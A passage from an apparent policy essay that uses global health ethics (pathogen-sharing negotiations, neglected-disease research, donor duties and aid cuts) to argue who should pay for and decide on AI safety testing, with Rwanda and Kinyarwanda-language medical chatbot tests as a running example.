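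Buder notes that both proposals include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, binding contracts, and permanent labels for tracing each sample and its data. They differ most on who controls the data and when a user's obligations begin.

Timing matters so much because the two sides can't deliver at the same time. A country can't take back a genome after posting it online, and the vaccine may be a year away. If a company then refuses to share the vaccine, the country has nothing left to withhold. But a scientist who has to sign an agreement before getting the genome takes on obligations for a product that may never exist, and people could die because of the delay. In Askell and colleagues' terms, both sides are highly exposed and neither trusts the other much.

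KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* describes a compromise proposed by James Love of Knowledge Ecology International. Anyone could use the data, but a company would have to sign a contract before selling a resulting product in a participating country. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, a nonprofit, replies that by then poorer countries would have lost their bargaining power, and a company that WHO approached five years later could just say no. Under Love's proposal, governments could still keep the product off their markets, which would be a strong threat if countries with large, rich markets took part. But a poor country acting alone would mostly be denying vaccines to its own people.

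Either side may also hope to do better outside the agreement. The United States has left WHO and is offering individual countries health aid in exchange for pathogen data. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a delegate from a developing country says that countries like theirs would accept no duty to share pathogens without access contracts and benefits early in an outbreak.

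The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026, and the Brazilian co-chair said it had brought significant progress on both access and benefits. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* reports that negotiators have planned three more rounds for January to March and still aim to finish by May 2027. Governments that negotiate over AI safety could face the same problem of who goes first. A developer that hands over a model for testing can't take back what the testers learn, and a government that promises market access in return for later safety reports may never receive them.

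### Countries with little to trade

Indonesia could bargain in 2007 because companies needed its virus samples, but changes in technology can remove this kind of bargaining power. Hampton points out that researchers can increasingly work from genetic data alone, while the influenza contracts are a condition of receiving physical samples. *Navigating the policy landscape* (2026) confirms that the data still fall outside the framework's definition of covered materials. The gap isn't urgent for flu, because all the major vaccine makers have already signed and must keep their promises whether they use samples or data. But Hampton concludes that global health should give up such trades and find another way to get medicines to the countries that need them.

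India can offer AI developers a very large market, and Britain can offer skilled testers. Rwanda can offer to host a laboratory, report incidents from its hospitals and help build tests in Kinyarwanda. But a developer will pay only for the value it receives from these contributions. Suppose a safety test in Kinyarwanda would cost $500,000, bring the company $200,000 in extra sales and spare Rwandan patients $5 million worth of harm. The test is worth doing, but a company that considers only its own gain won't pay for it. If the company's model is what endangers them, the patients can still demand the test as a matter of justice.

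Countries with little to trade do better when they bargain as a group. The influenza framework spends its preparation money mainly where laboratories and health systems are weak, so a country can benefit without having supplied a valuable virus. African governments could similarly negotiate together over access to their AI markets and ask for tests in all their main languages. Such groups are hard to keep together because the members with the most to offer are also the most likely to get a better deal alone. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute told NPR that the American offers of aid in exchange for data are "like termites in the wood of the house that we're trying to build".

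## Checking whether an argument from global health carries over to AI

Manufacturers help pay for a public network of flu laboratories. This shows that AI developers should help pay for a network of testing laboratories only if the facts that make the charge fair for flu are also true of AI. Even if they aren't, the flu network is a good source of ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* explains that people use analogies for both purposes, to justify conclusions and to come up with ideas.

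To check an argument from health, work through these steps.

1. Write it as a list of premises, and separate the claims about facts from the claims about what is right.
2. Rewrite each factual premise for AI, and look for evidence about AI that it is true.
3. If a premise fails, see whether the argument still works without it, or with a narrower version.
4. Ask whether AI supplies a reason that the health argument lacked.
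5. State the conclusion again, since it has probably changed.

Moral premises usually carry over to AI, but they need checking too. *Ethics and health research priority setting* (Millum, Sandman and Pinxten, 2024) gives the standard case for studying common diseases that drug companies neglect, which is that it is unfair for people to have worse access to health care because they are poor. If we replace "health care" with "AI safety testing", the claim is plausible only where a missing test puts something as important as health at risk. The claim would apply to testing a medical chatbot, for example, but not to testing one that writes birthday poems.

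Six differences between health research and AI safety affect most of these arguments.

### Who creates the danger

A drug company that ignores Chagas disease leaves patients no worse off than if the company didn't exist, but a frontier developer that releases an untested model may leave people much worse off. This difference strengthens the claim of justice against developers, and it means that nobody should describe a developer's tests of its own model as generosity. It doesn't show that Norway, which has no frontier developer, has a duty to provide tests.

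Health problems can also be someone's fault, as when UN peacekeepers caused a cholera outbreak in Haiti in 2010. Pierson and Millum argue that if Haitians would benefit from health research and are unlikely to get full compensation in other ways, research funders within the UN might have a duty to pay for some of that research. A defender of the comparison can therefore say that the health debate already includes duties that come from causing harm.

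Pierson and Millum think research is rarely the best way to make up for harm, because its benefits tend to be spread thinly and arrive late. A family that has already lost someone to cholera needs other kinds of help. But testing a model before release can prevent the harm. An argument that covers a few unusual cases in health therefore covers most frontier models, and it supports testing more directly than it supports medical research.

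### How well anyone can measure it

Health researchers can say roughly how much illness and death each disease causes. Millum proposed a way to use these figures, which Millum and colleagues describe. A disease is underfunded worldwide if

its share of research funding < its share of the global disease burden,

after weighting the burden for severity and allowing for how promising the science is. In the old figures that Pogge cites, malaria, pneumonia, diarrhoea and tuberculosis had a share of the burden about 68 times their share of the money, which is hard to explain by a lack of promising science.

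Nobody can do this calculation for AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends measuring *harmful capability uplift*, the advantage a determined user gets from a model compared with search engines, public documents and ordinary software. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all promised to watch for something like this. But they use different tasks and criteria and report their results differently, so outsiders can't compare the results or build on them. Even good uplift figures would only show what an attacker could do with a model, and wouldn't predict how many attackers will try.

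Uncertainty about AI risks and the benefits of safety research weakens arguments from beneficence, particularly the duty of easy rescue, which requires a large and likely benefit. It also weakens the complaint that poor countries get less than their fair share of safety research, since nobody can calculate that share. It weakens the claim against developers less, because they owe precautions even while experts disagree about the odds of harm.

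A defender of the comparison could reply that health funders hardly use their own figures. Millum and colleagues cite a finding that few of the largest public and nonprofit funders explicitly tell reviewers to consider how big a health problem is or who would benefit. Research also has unpredictable results. When scientists sequenced the genome of a mouse leukaemia virus for a cancer programme, they didn't know the sequence would later help others classify HIV.

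This reply is right about how funders behave, but critics can still use the figures to show that a funder has neglected tuberculosis, whereas critics of AI funding have no comparable figures. AI catastrophes are more like pandemics, whose burden is also unknown until they happen. In the meantime, a common method for measuring uplift would be good shared safety work to fund, because people could use it in every later argument about who owes what.

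### When sharing helps a rival

A country that shares a malaria treatment rarely gives its rivals a weapon. AI safety work is riskier to share because it overlaps with work on making models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Some safety measures need advanced AI to work, and research on them may make AI more advanced. Better tools for seeing what happens inside a model, for example, can help people both supervise it and build a more powerful one. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, as a safety technique that also improves performance.

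Safety work varies a lot in how much it overlaps with capability research. Blomquist and colleagues think developers can clearly separate some kinds from capability research, including tools that detect harmful content, plans for responding to incidents, and mechanisms for shutting a system down. They don't think this is true of alignment research, reliability improvements, or methods for supervising very capable models.

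Besides capability gains, governments worry that a partner might learn military or commercial secrets or tamper with a shared system. Bucknall and colleagues consider how these dangers apply to four areas where rival states might cooperate.

| Area | What a rival might gain | A safer way to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Details of a data centre's hardware and security, or a hidden way to fake compliance | Develop the tools in public and pay people to find flaws |
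| Shared protocols | Standards that favour its own companies | Write down only what everyone already knows |
| Shared infrastructure | Computing power for building dangerous systems, or a chance to tamper | Share general testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect |
| Evaluations | Techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, or secrets about weapons | Test for false or biased answers instead of weapons skills |

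The techniques in the last row illustrate the overlap. Telling a model to "think step by step" helps testers find out what it can do. It also makes the model better at many tasks, and some reasoning models now receive the instruction automatically.

All this weakens the argument from easy rescue, because copying a file isn't cheap if attackers might get hold of it. It also makes mutual benefit harder to achieve between rivals. It doesn't cancel a claim of justice, but the claimant may have to do without details that would help attackers. (Rwanda is hardly a rival of the United States, so the worry there is about leaks.)

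Medicine has had the same problem with research on dangerous pathogens. Selgelid recounts that scientists engineered a more dangerous strain of mousepox in 2001, built a live polio virus from chemicals in 2002 and reconstructed the 1918 flu virus in 2005. Critics said that publishing the details gave terrorists recipes. The fiercest dispute was about experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first recommended publishing the findings without the detailed methods, then approved full publication of revised versions, which appeared in 2012. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year, and in 2014 the US government paused funding for some of it.

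So the comparison holds if we choose the right part of health research. The board's first idea, to publish the finding and hold back the method, suits AI well, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest a similar approach in which trusted intermediaries could pass on safety advances without the sensitive details. The dispute also shows that caution may shut out scientists in less wealthy countries, which was one reason some people opposed restricting the flu experiments to laboratories with the highest level of containment. A rule that only the most secure laboratories may hold certain AI tests would exclude Kigali in the same way.

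### Who suffers most

In 1990 a commission on health research complained of a "gross mismatch" between the world's illnesses, which were overwhelmingly in poor countries, and its research, which overwhelmingly concerned the problems of rich ones. Drug companies neglect snakebite, leprosy and dengue fever because most people affected can't afford expensive drugs.

Many AI dangers threaten rich countries as well as poor ones. An AI-assisted attack on banks or power grids, for example, could do at least as much damage in London as in Kigali. Blomquist and colleagues point out that most of the risk may come from a handful of countries, while the consequences reach everyone. This weakens arguments based on the special claims of the poor but strengthens the argument from mutual benefit, because a rich state that pays for protection against such attacks also protects itself.

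COVID-19 suggests that a shared danger can still hurt the poor most if they have less protection. The virus infected people everywhere, but poorer countries were the last to get vaccines. Rwanda might similarly take much longer than Britain to recover from the same attack.

Some AI failures, like some diseases, are neglected because the people affected are poor. Suppose a company tests its medical chatbot in Icelandic but not in Kinyarwanda. Icelandic has far fewer speakers, so the likely explanation is that Icelanders can pay more. Millum and colleagues distinguish diseases that companies neglect because the patients are poor from those neglected because few people anywhere have them. They find the argument for funding research on rare diseases less straightforward. By the same reasoning, the case for funding tests in a language with 2,000 speakers is harder to make than the case for Kinyarwanda,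 which has millions. The argument from neglected diseases applies to a test if someone would already have paid for it had the same number of rich people needed it.

### What customers already pay for

A bank won't buy an AI agent that leaks its customers' data, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix the leak. This kind of safety research at least partly pays for itself. That weakens the case for giving developers public money and makes it easier to find companies that will contribute out of self-interest.

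But companies pay for most health research too, and the market still leaves out patients who can't pay. It also tends to neglect research that doesn't lead to a product, such as studies of how to get existing treatments to more people. If the comparison holds, AI should have similar gaps, and there is good reason to think it does. Customers will pay for an agent that doesn't delete their files, but few will pay extra for a model because it refuses to help a stranger attack someone else, and some will be annoyed when it refuses a harmless request by mistake. Competition makes this worse because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, it gives companies a reason to put most of their people and AI systems to work on capabilities.

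This difference is mostly one of degree. It mainly affects how much a funder should pay, because the funder should subtract whatever customers would pay for anyway.

### How fast the problem changes

Buder reports that on 22 May 2026, WHO's members gave negotiators another year to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on sharing pathogens. An AI model may be obsolete by the time they finish, while a malaria parasite will be much the same.

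*Against racing to AGI* points out that if developers replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation in safety research. Suppose a fund takes nine months to award a grant. If a generation of models lasts a year, the researchers get three months with the current one. If it lasts six months, the next generation is released before the money arrives.

The speed of AI progress strengthens the case for making developers responsible for testing, because they can start before anyone else has the model. It also makes a single gift less likely to provide lasting help, since a donated test may soon become so easy that it no longer separates good models from bad ones. Long negotiations become less attractive too, even when every party would gain from a deal.

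Defenders of the comparison can point out that flu viruses also keep changing, and the laboratory network keeps up without a new treaty each winter. Health organisations can also move quickly if they already have the money. Gavi, which helps poorer countries get vaccines, created a First Response Fund that helped it send mpox vaccines to Africa quickly. These are good examples for AI safety work, and they suggest funding permanent staff and reserves rather than paying for one test at a time.

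Such arrangements take years to build, but a single budget can shrink them. Millum, Aguilera and colleagues (2026) warn in *The imperative to embed ethics in health research priority-setting* that other traditional donors and companies are unlikely to fully make up for recent cuts to national research budgets and foreign aid.

### When the AI risk is a disease

Some of these differences disappear if the danger is a biological weapon made with AI's help. In *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, Gavi's chief executive argues for collective funding roughly as follows.

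1. AI has made it much easier for small groups to engineer dangerous pathogens.
2. An outbreak can threaten people everywhere, and they need much the same protection whether it is natural or deliberate.
3. That protection includes emergency vaccine stockpiles, money that is available at short notice, and regional vaccine factories, all of which are global public goods.
4. Donors are cutting the aid that pays for these things and spending more on conventional defence.
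5. So countries should fund them together, predictably and reliably.

The second and third premises are already about health, so they don't need to carry over to AI. The first is about AI and has the weakest support. Gavi's chief executive bases it on discussions at the 2026 Munich Security Conference and doesn't estimate how much easier AI has made an attack. Gavi would also receive some of the money. But the conclusion depends little on the first premise, since natural outbreaks are reason enough to keep vaccine stockpiles.

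The argument here rests mostly on mutual benefit. Gavi's chief executive suggests thinking of foreign aid partly as a way to reduce poverty and partly as a way to finance public goods. The distinction is useful because a government that pays for a stockpile to protect its own people shouldn't count all of that spending as a gift to the poor.

Because AI adds to the danger, developers may also owe money that Gavi's chief executive doesn't ask them for. Suppose preparing for natural outbreaks costs $10 billion a year and AI raises the cost to $12 billion. Under the polluter-pays principle, developers would owe at most the extra $2 billion. Governments and other funders would still have to share the other $10 billion, as they would without AI.

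Gavi's argument also supports some kinds of sharing much better than others. A vaccine dose doesn't help an attacker, but a detailed test of whether a model can design a pathogen might. It therefore makes sense to spread vaccines and emergency money widely, but the argument doesn't justify a worldwide network of laboratories that test AI models for weapons capabilities. It makes more sense to keep those tests in a few secure places and tell everyone else which models failed and what to do about it.

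### One argument from start to finish

A UN delegate might argue that, just as rich states should fund research on the diseases of the poor, states that lead in AI should fund safety testing for states without it.

1. Some serious diseases mainly harm people in poor countries.
2. Drug companies and poor governments don't pay for enough research on them.
3. More research would probably lead to treatments that these people could use.
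4. Rich states could pay for the research at a modest cost.
5. States should prevent serious harm to people who lack protection because they are poor, if the cost is modest.
6. So rich states should fund research on the diseases of the poor.

The first four premises are factual and the fifth is moral. Here is what happens to them when the subject is AI.

| Premise for AI | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
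| 1. Untested models mainly harm people in states that can't test them | Partly. It holds for failures in local languages and conditions, but not for attacks that cross borders |
| 2. Developers and those states don't pay for enough testing | Partly. Developers test most where customers can pay, but they may owe much more than they do |
| 3. Testing would help those people | Only if someone can act on the results, for example a hospital that can switch to another model |
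| 4. AI-leading states could pay at a modest cost | Usually, but some tests would be dangerous to share |
| 5. States should prevent serious harm to people who lack protection because they are poor, if the cost is modest | Yes, where the harm is as serious as disease |

The fifth premise is less controversial than it looks. Pierson and Millum note that even philosophers who think justice applies only within a state accept some duties to people outside it.

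The delegate has also changed who pays. Under the health argument, states should pay because they are rich, but under the AI version they should pay because they lead in AI. Norway is rich and has no frontier developer, while China has several leading developers but a much lower income per person. If wealth is the reason to pay, Norway should contribute as well, but if the reason is leadership in AI, the delegate needs another premise, such as that the leading states allow their companies to endanger people abroad.

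The argument from global health carries over to AI only in a weaker form. Rich states should help pay for testing when a model could seriously harm people the market neglects, someone where those people live can use the results, and nobody can get the developer to pay. They don't have to fund every kind of test for every state without a laboratory.

The conclusion about developers is stronger than anything in the health argument. Under the health argument, a rich state may refuse to help once the cost is no longer modest. A developer that sells a medical model in Rwanda can't use expense as a reason to skip testing in Kinyarwanda, because it can choose not to sell the model for that use.

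The states that lead in AI can require their own companies to run safety tests, which may help Rwanda more than a grant would. These states also have their own reasons to look for dangers that cross borders, and they can often share the results cheaply, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3.

The delegate would therefore do better to make several requests. Rwanda could ask the developer to test the product it sells there, ask the US and UK governments to warn it about dangers they have already found, and ask rich states in general, including Norway, to help train people who can act on the test results and warnings.

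### Choosing a better comparison

Neglected diseases are a good comparison for a chatbot that nobody has tested in Kinyarwanda, but other AI problems have closer relatives.

The comparison with **pandemic preparedness** applies when trouble could start anywhere, nobody can measure the damage in advance, and the countries that pay are also at risk. It is useful for thinking about incident warnings, emergency funds and recovery from attacks, but less so for deciding whom to charge for the danger, because most outbreaks have no culprit.

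**Climate adaptation**, or preparing for the damage from warming, is the better comparison when a few countries create most of the danger and others have to protect themselves. Blomquist and colleagues quote an estimate that the countries of the Global North have used more than three times their share of the atmosphere's room for emissions, while the poorest tenth of humanity has produced less than 1% of the carbon dioxide. The UN climate convention accordingly gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities". Poorer countries also worried that limits on emissions would slow their growth, and they may have the same worry about AI safety rules. The comparison is weaker for calculating how much each country should pay, because AI risk has no unit of measurement equivalent to tonnes of emissions.

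**Nuclear safety** resembles the testing of frontier models because a few operators run dangerous systems and some of the knowledge is secret. According to Blomquist and colleagues, it developed mainly through national regulation. The accident at Three Mile Island led to improvements in the United States first, and these later contributed to international standards. Rivals shared some safety technology even during the Cold War. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both sides gained from avoiding an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The comparison fails once a developer lets people download its model, because a regulator cannot shut down every copy as it could a reactor.

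## Assigning duties to governments, international bodies, charities and companies

Rwanda could ask a developer to test its medical chatbot, the American and British governments to pass on warnings, and Norway to help train staff. Each could reply that someone else should act first. Pierson and Millum offer a way to judge such replies, because they distinguish the duties that all organisations have from those that one organisation has because of its role or its past.

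### General, constitutive and acquired duties

*General duties*, including justice and beneficence, apply to every organisation. Pierson and Millum think these duties give a research funder reason to favour the projects with the most social value.

A *constitutive duty* is one an organisation has because of the kind of organisation it is. For example, many people think a state owes more to its residents than to other people, because residents pay its taxes and obey its laws on the condition that it serves them.

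An *acquired duty* comes from what an organisation has done, such as making a promise, accepting a benefit or causing harm. In 2005 an American research agency agreed to help fund a research centre in Chennai. From then on, its officials owed that centre the promised help, which they didn't owe to an equally deserving centre in another city.

An organisation starts with general duties, but it may depart from them and favour some people over others when its role or history gives it a strong enough reason.

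### Governments

Governments must distribute tax money justly, but it is less clear whether they should put their own residents first. *Cosmopolitans* think the same principles of distributive justice apply across borders as within them, so a government should fund the research with the greatest value worldwide. *Statists* think a government has much stricter duties to its own population than to foreigners. Schaefer gives several reasons for giving residents some priority: they supply the money, they live under the government's coercive power, and the government usually understands their needs better than those of foreigners.

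Pierson and Millum lean towards the cosmopolitan view, since nobody chooses where to be born. But they expect the two sides to disagree less in practice than in theory. A funding agency that takes the statist view still has reason to fund work on epidemics abroad, and one that takes the cosmopolitan view may still fund local researchers because it knows which of them are good.

For **a state with frontier developers**, such as the United States or China, the two views differ even less. A test that stops a model from helping criminals attack American banks also protects banks in Kigali. The state's strongest duty is to make its companies test and repair their models, because it alone has legal power over them. The need to keep some weapons tests secret can outweigh part of this duty. Fear of falling behind a rival is a weaker excuse, because the state's own residents are among the first an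 untested model endangers. A state can also acquire duties to foreigners. If it forbids a company to warn Rwandan hospitals about a known fault, it shares the blame for any harm the fault does to their patients.

**A state without frontier developers** has a narrower duty. It owes its residents some protection from the models they use, which means knowing what its hospitals and ministries have bought and having someone who can understand a safety report. More urgent needs can outweigh this. A health ministry that can't afford enough malaria drugs may be right to put off hiring a model evaluator. Norway can afford both, and its wealth also gives it a stronger general duty to help other countries.

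### International bodies and charities

States support international bodies to solve problems they can't solve alone. Pierson and Millum conclude that such bodies should fund research for populations whose needs no state or other funder will meet, help poorer countries build up their own research, and pay for work that needs coordination. These bodies should also be impartial, so they acquire few duties to particular populations. For AI, this suggests that **an international body** should work on common reporting formats and on tests for countries too small or poor to interest developers. Its limited mandate means it can't order a company to hand over a model. It may also have to keep a promise to one member before helping a needier one.

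**A charity** has to answer to its donors, who gave money for a stated purpose, and to the state, which gave up tax revenue on the understanding that the charity would do something useful. In Pierson and Millum's example, the American Heart Association should give the highest priority to cost-effective research on heart disease and stroke that helps the neediest patients, but it needn't fund equally good research on other diseases.

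A charity that exists to prevent AI catastrophes can therefore decline to pay for a test of a medical chatbot in Kinyarwanda. A charity whose mission is "safe AI for everyone" would find refusing harder to justify. Either may have to act outside its mission when it can easily prevent harm, such as by passing on a warning it happens to receive.

### Companies and their shareholders

A developer's managers might say they owe their shareholders a profit and can't give the money away. Ethicists disagree about whether managers must maximise profits or should also consider customers and communities. Pierson and Millum address this by asking why states let companies exist.

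1. States grant companies limited liability, patents and other privileges because well-regulated markets tend to serve society better than central planning.
2. Managers' duty to their shareholders depends on that justification.
3. Making money from a market failure doesn't serve society.
4. So managers can't owe it to their shareholders to profit from a market failure.

Pierson and Millum's main example is fluconazole, which treats infections in people with AIDS. In 2000 Pfizer charged more than 28 times as much for it in South Africa as a generic version cost in Thailand. This was legal, and the South African government shared the blame, since Brazil had got a lower price by threatening to make or import generic versions. Pierson and Millum still conclude that a company which takes advantage of such a failure acquires a duty to help put things right. It should ideally help the people who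 suffered, or fund other socially valuable research if it can't identify them.

Selling an untested model is a familiar market failure, because people who neither buy nor sell the model bear part of the harm. **A frontier developer** therefore can't cite its shareholders' interests as a reason to skip testing its own models. Shareholders have a better case against contributing without limit to everyone else's research. Pierson and Millum ask companies to do valuable research "consistent with reasonable returns", but what counts as reasonable is open to dispute.

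The part of their argument that lets a company make up for a failure with other contributions shouldn't carry over to AI. A developer might release an untested model and fund valuable research instead, for example by donating a laboratory to a university. South Africans had already gone without fluconazole, but a developer that hasn't yet released its model can still prevent the harm, so it has to do the tests first, whatever else it contributes.

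Employees take on these duties to the extent that their jobs give them a choice. A manager who allocates computing time may be unable to double the safety budget, but can make sure testers cover languages besides English. Pierson and Millum think an executive probably doesn't have to fund research if doing so would get her fired.

**A company that releases models openly**, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, has a duty not to endanger people, whether or not it makes a profit. Open release has real advantages. For example, a hospital in Kigali can test the model itself and keep using it even if the company closes. But the company can't recall or repair copies that others have downloaded. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can leave some checks until after release, because it can fix a fault for every user at once. A company that releases openly should do those checks before release.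 It should also test how the model behaves without its safeguards, because someone will remove them. That person is also responsible, but may be impossible to find. The best reason for doing less is that the model adds little danger, for instance because people can already download a more capable one.

| Who | Strongest duty | What could limit or outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| State with frontier developers | Make its companies test and repair their models | The need to keep dangerous details secret |
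| State without them | Protect residents from the models they use | More urgent needs, if it is poor |
| International body | Do what states can't or won't do | Its mandate, and promises to particular members |
| Charity | Fund the most valuable work within its mission | An easy rescue outside the mission |
| Frontier developer | Test and repair its own models | For its own models, very little; for wider research, a reasonable return to shareholders |
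| Company that releases openly | Finish the tests before release, including tests without safeguards | Evidence that the model adds little danger |

### Who pays and who decides

A British team writing a medical test for Rwanda in London might include questions about drugs that Rwandan clinics don't stock. If Britain instead told Rwanda to write its own test and sent nothing, the test might never be written. *Justice and responsibility in climate change adaptation research* (Ferguson, Atuire and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two failures in climate adaptation research and calls them domination and abandonment.

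They propose dividing the work between richer and poorer countries. Richer countries have *enabling* responsibilities, which are to provide money, data, methods and training. Poorer countries have *enacting* responsibilities, which are to decide what to study, what counts as success and which risks are acceptable, and then to carry out their plans. Both share some responsibilities, such as agreeing on common measures so that researchers can compare results from different places.

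Ferguson and colleagues give separate reasons for who should pay and who should decide. Richer countries should pay because they produced most of the emissions, gained from them, or are best able to help. People who disagree about which reason is correct can still agree on who should pay, so the researchers suggest paying now and continuing the argument later. Poorer countries should decide because of *subsidiarity*, the principle that decisions belong with the level of government closest to the problem and that higher levels should help without taking over.

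This division of duties works well for testing a medical chatbot in Kinyarwanda. A foreign institute could supply testing software and computing time and train Rwandan evaluators. Rwandan doctors would choose the questions and decide how to weigh a dangerous answer against a needless refusal, since a refusal matters more where the nearest doctor is a day's walk away. The two sides would agree on a format for the results so that evaluators in Kigali could compare them with results from Nairobi.

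AI also differs from climate adaptation in that a company sells the product. If Britain paid for the whole test, it would relieve the developer of its own responsibility. The developer should therefore do much of the enabling, by giving the evaluators access to its model and paying for the testing. Someone else should choose the pass mark, which Ferguson and colleagues' distinction allows even though the developer pays.

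Assigning duties to whoever is closest to the problem is less useful for dangers that cross borders, because no single country is closest. Ferguson and colleagues allow for expertise and capacity when they consider who should coordinate shared work, and these criteria would favour an experienced institute.

Local officials may also not want doctors to publish a bad result about a chatbot their ministry has just bought. Ferguson and colleagues say donors shouldn't replace local authority with their own, but needn't defer to domestic bodies that have little legitimacy. A donor could reasonably insist that doctors and patients help write the test and that the ministry can't suppress the results.

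### What poorer states owe

Once Rwanda has trained evaluators and a working test, it has a duty to use them that it didn't have before. Barugahare and Lie (2015), in *Obligations of low income countries in ensuring equity in global health financing*, go further and argue that poor states owe money from the start. They think every low-income government should spend the same minimum percentage of its domestic budget on health, and richer countries should pay for whatever is still missing from a basic package of care. For each person,

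outside help = cost of the package − (fixed percentage × domestic budget per person).

If the result is negative, the country needs no help. The example uses an assumed package cost of $60 per person a year and the 15% target that African governments set themselves in the 2001 Abuja declaration. The budget figures are from around 2010.

| Country | Domestic budget per person | Share it spent on health | What it would owe at 15% | Outside help |
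|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | $130 | 23.3% | $19.50 | $40.50 |
| Uganda | $152 | 7.4% | $22.80 | $37.20 |
| Kenya | $226 | 5.4% | $33.90 | $26.10 |
| Namibia | $2,400 | 6.5% | $60, the full cost | None |

Rwanda was doing more than its share and still couldn't afford the package. Namibia could have paid for the whole package itself, yet between 2000 and 2010 it received about $188 million from the Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Barugahare and Lie call claims to aid like Namibia's unjust while poorer countries are still waiting for it.

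The fixed percentage also shows whether a government is unable to pay or simply refuses. If a war or an epidemic has emptied its treasury, everyone should share the shortfall. If it refuses, Barugahare and Lie think richer countries shouldn't fill the gap, because that would reward the refusal and overcharge foreign taxpayers. But richer countries must still pay their own part, since they owe it to the citizens and not to the government. This is fair between governments but hard on patients, who go without part of their care because of a budget they had little say in. (Whether anyone should cover for a party that doesn't pay is partly a matter of how to calculate shares.)

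There is some evidence that aid can weaken a government's own effort. Barugahare and Lie report that domestic health spending fell as a share of the budget in 12 African countries between 2000 and 2010, though they accept that spending limits linked to the International Monetary Fund may have contributed. More recently, when American AIDS money stopped, Kenya suffered more than South Africa because it depended more on that money, even though its constitutional right to health is stronger. A speaker quoted in allAfrica's *What the AIDS Funding Withdrawal Revealed About African Health Law* says a state can't outsource a constitutional duty to a donor. Semafor's *Africa’s aid dependency was never Washington’s to fix* also argues for self-reliance, while insisting that rich countries keep their responsibilities.

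Nobody has agreed on or priced a basic package for AI safety. It might consist of a few people who can read safety reports, a place to report incidents, and local tests of the models in hospitals and public services. If this cost $2 million a year and each state owed up to 0.05% of its domestic budget, a state with a budget of $1 billion would pay $500,000 and could ask for the remaining $1.5 million. One with a budget of $5 billion would owe up to $2.5 million, so it would pay the full $2 million itself.

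Unlike health care, such an office costs nearly as much for two million people as for twenty million. Small poor states would therefore need far more help per person, unless they shared an office with their neighbours. This is a good argument for Rwanda's offer to host testing for other African countries.

### Duties from promises

A promise can turn a loose general duty into a duty to somebody in particular. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, which promised, among other things, to advance AI safety research. Apple joined them in 2024.

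In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues. The companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

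Twelve of the 16 companies earned the point for advancing AI safety research, all except Adobe, Inflection, Palantir and Stability AI. But the promise was so vague that the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Amazon, for example, earned its point by developing and sharing tools for safeguards and safety evaluations. Companies did worse on some of the more specific indicators. Only five had reported safety evaluations of their main model, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government.

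A company could score zero on a promise it had kept if it didn't publish the evidence. It could also earn a point for research it would have done without the promise. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the commitments.

The larger problem is that the research promise was too vague for anyone to tell what would break it. A company that published one safety paper a year could claim to have kept it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a goal and the evidence that would show success, suit the company's business, and allow the public to check them. For instance, a developer might promise to test its medical model in Kinyarwanda by 1 June and send the results to Rwanda's health ministry.

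It also matters who received the promise. The companies made their promises to the White House, so the US government has the clearest complaint if they break them. A hospital in Kigali would have to rely mainly on its claim of justice, unless the companies had also made their promises to the hospital.

### Duties from reliance

Donors can also create duties without promising anything, by leading other people to depend on them. Many legal systems recognise a similar principle, called estoppel. According to *A Fundamental Shift in Power*, an article on disputes between investors and states, someone's words or conduct can create an enforceable claim if another party foreseeably and reasonably relies on them and is harmed as a result. The rules vary between countries.

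Disappointing someone's expectation does not always wrong them. *Climate Justice and the Duty of Restitution* explains that an expectation is legitimate only if there are good reasons to think it will come true and it has the right connection to justice. A burglar may have good reasons to expect to keep stolen silver, but the owner wrongs no one by taking it back.

The American aid cuts are a test of this idea. The United States supplied 29% of all health aid to low- and middle-income countries in 2023. It paused its foreign aid in January 2025 and two months later announced it was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes, according to *The perceived impacts of United States foreign development assistance reductions*. In *Legitimate expectations and the abrupt cessation of US aid*, Beyrer (2026) asks whether ending aid this way violated human rights. In extracts that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) circulated,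 Beyrer cites projections of 6–19 million deaths over ten years and calls for decision-makers to be held accountable.

The argument from legitimate expectations runs as follows.

1. Years of steady funding gave clinics and health ministries good reason to expect that American support wouldn't stop overnight.
2. They relied on it when they hired staff, ordered drugs and decided what to pay for themselves.
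3. Their expectation was just, because patients weren't trying to keep something that rightly belonged to others.
4. So the United States owed them time to adjust.

Congress decides on aid every year, so an American official could rightly say that nobody had good reason to count on it for ever. But the argument requires only that recipients could expect reasonable notice. *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance* points out that the sudden cuts made it difficult for national health programmes to adapt. A government that announced the same cuts three years ahead might still fail in its duty to help, but it wouldn't have broken its duty to give reasonable notice.

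*Not Every Country Can Absorb a Shock*, which looks at Nepal and Afghanistan, proposes a minimum standard called transition discipline. It would require donors that withdraw from essential services to make their departure foreseeable, share responsibility for what follows, and be open about what they are doing.

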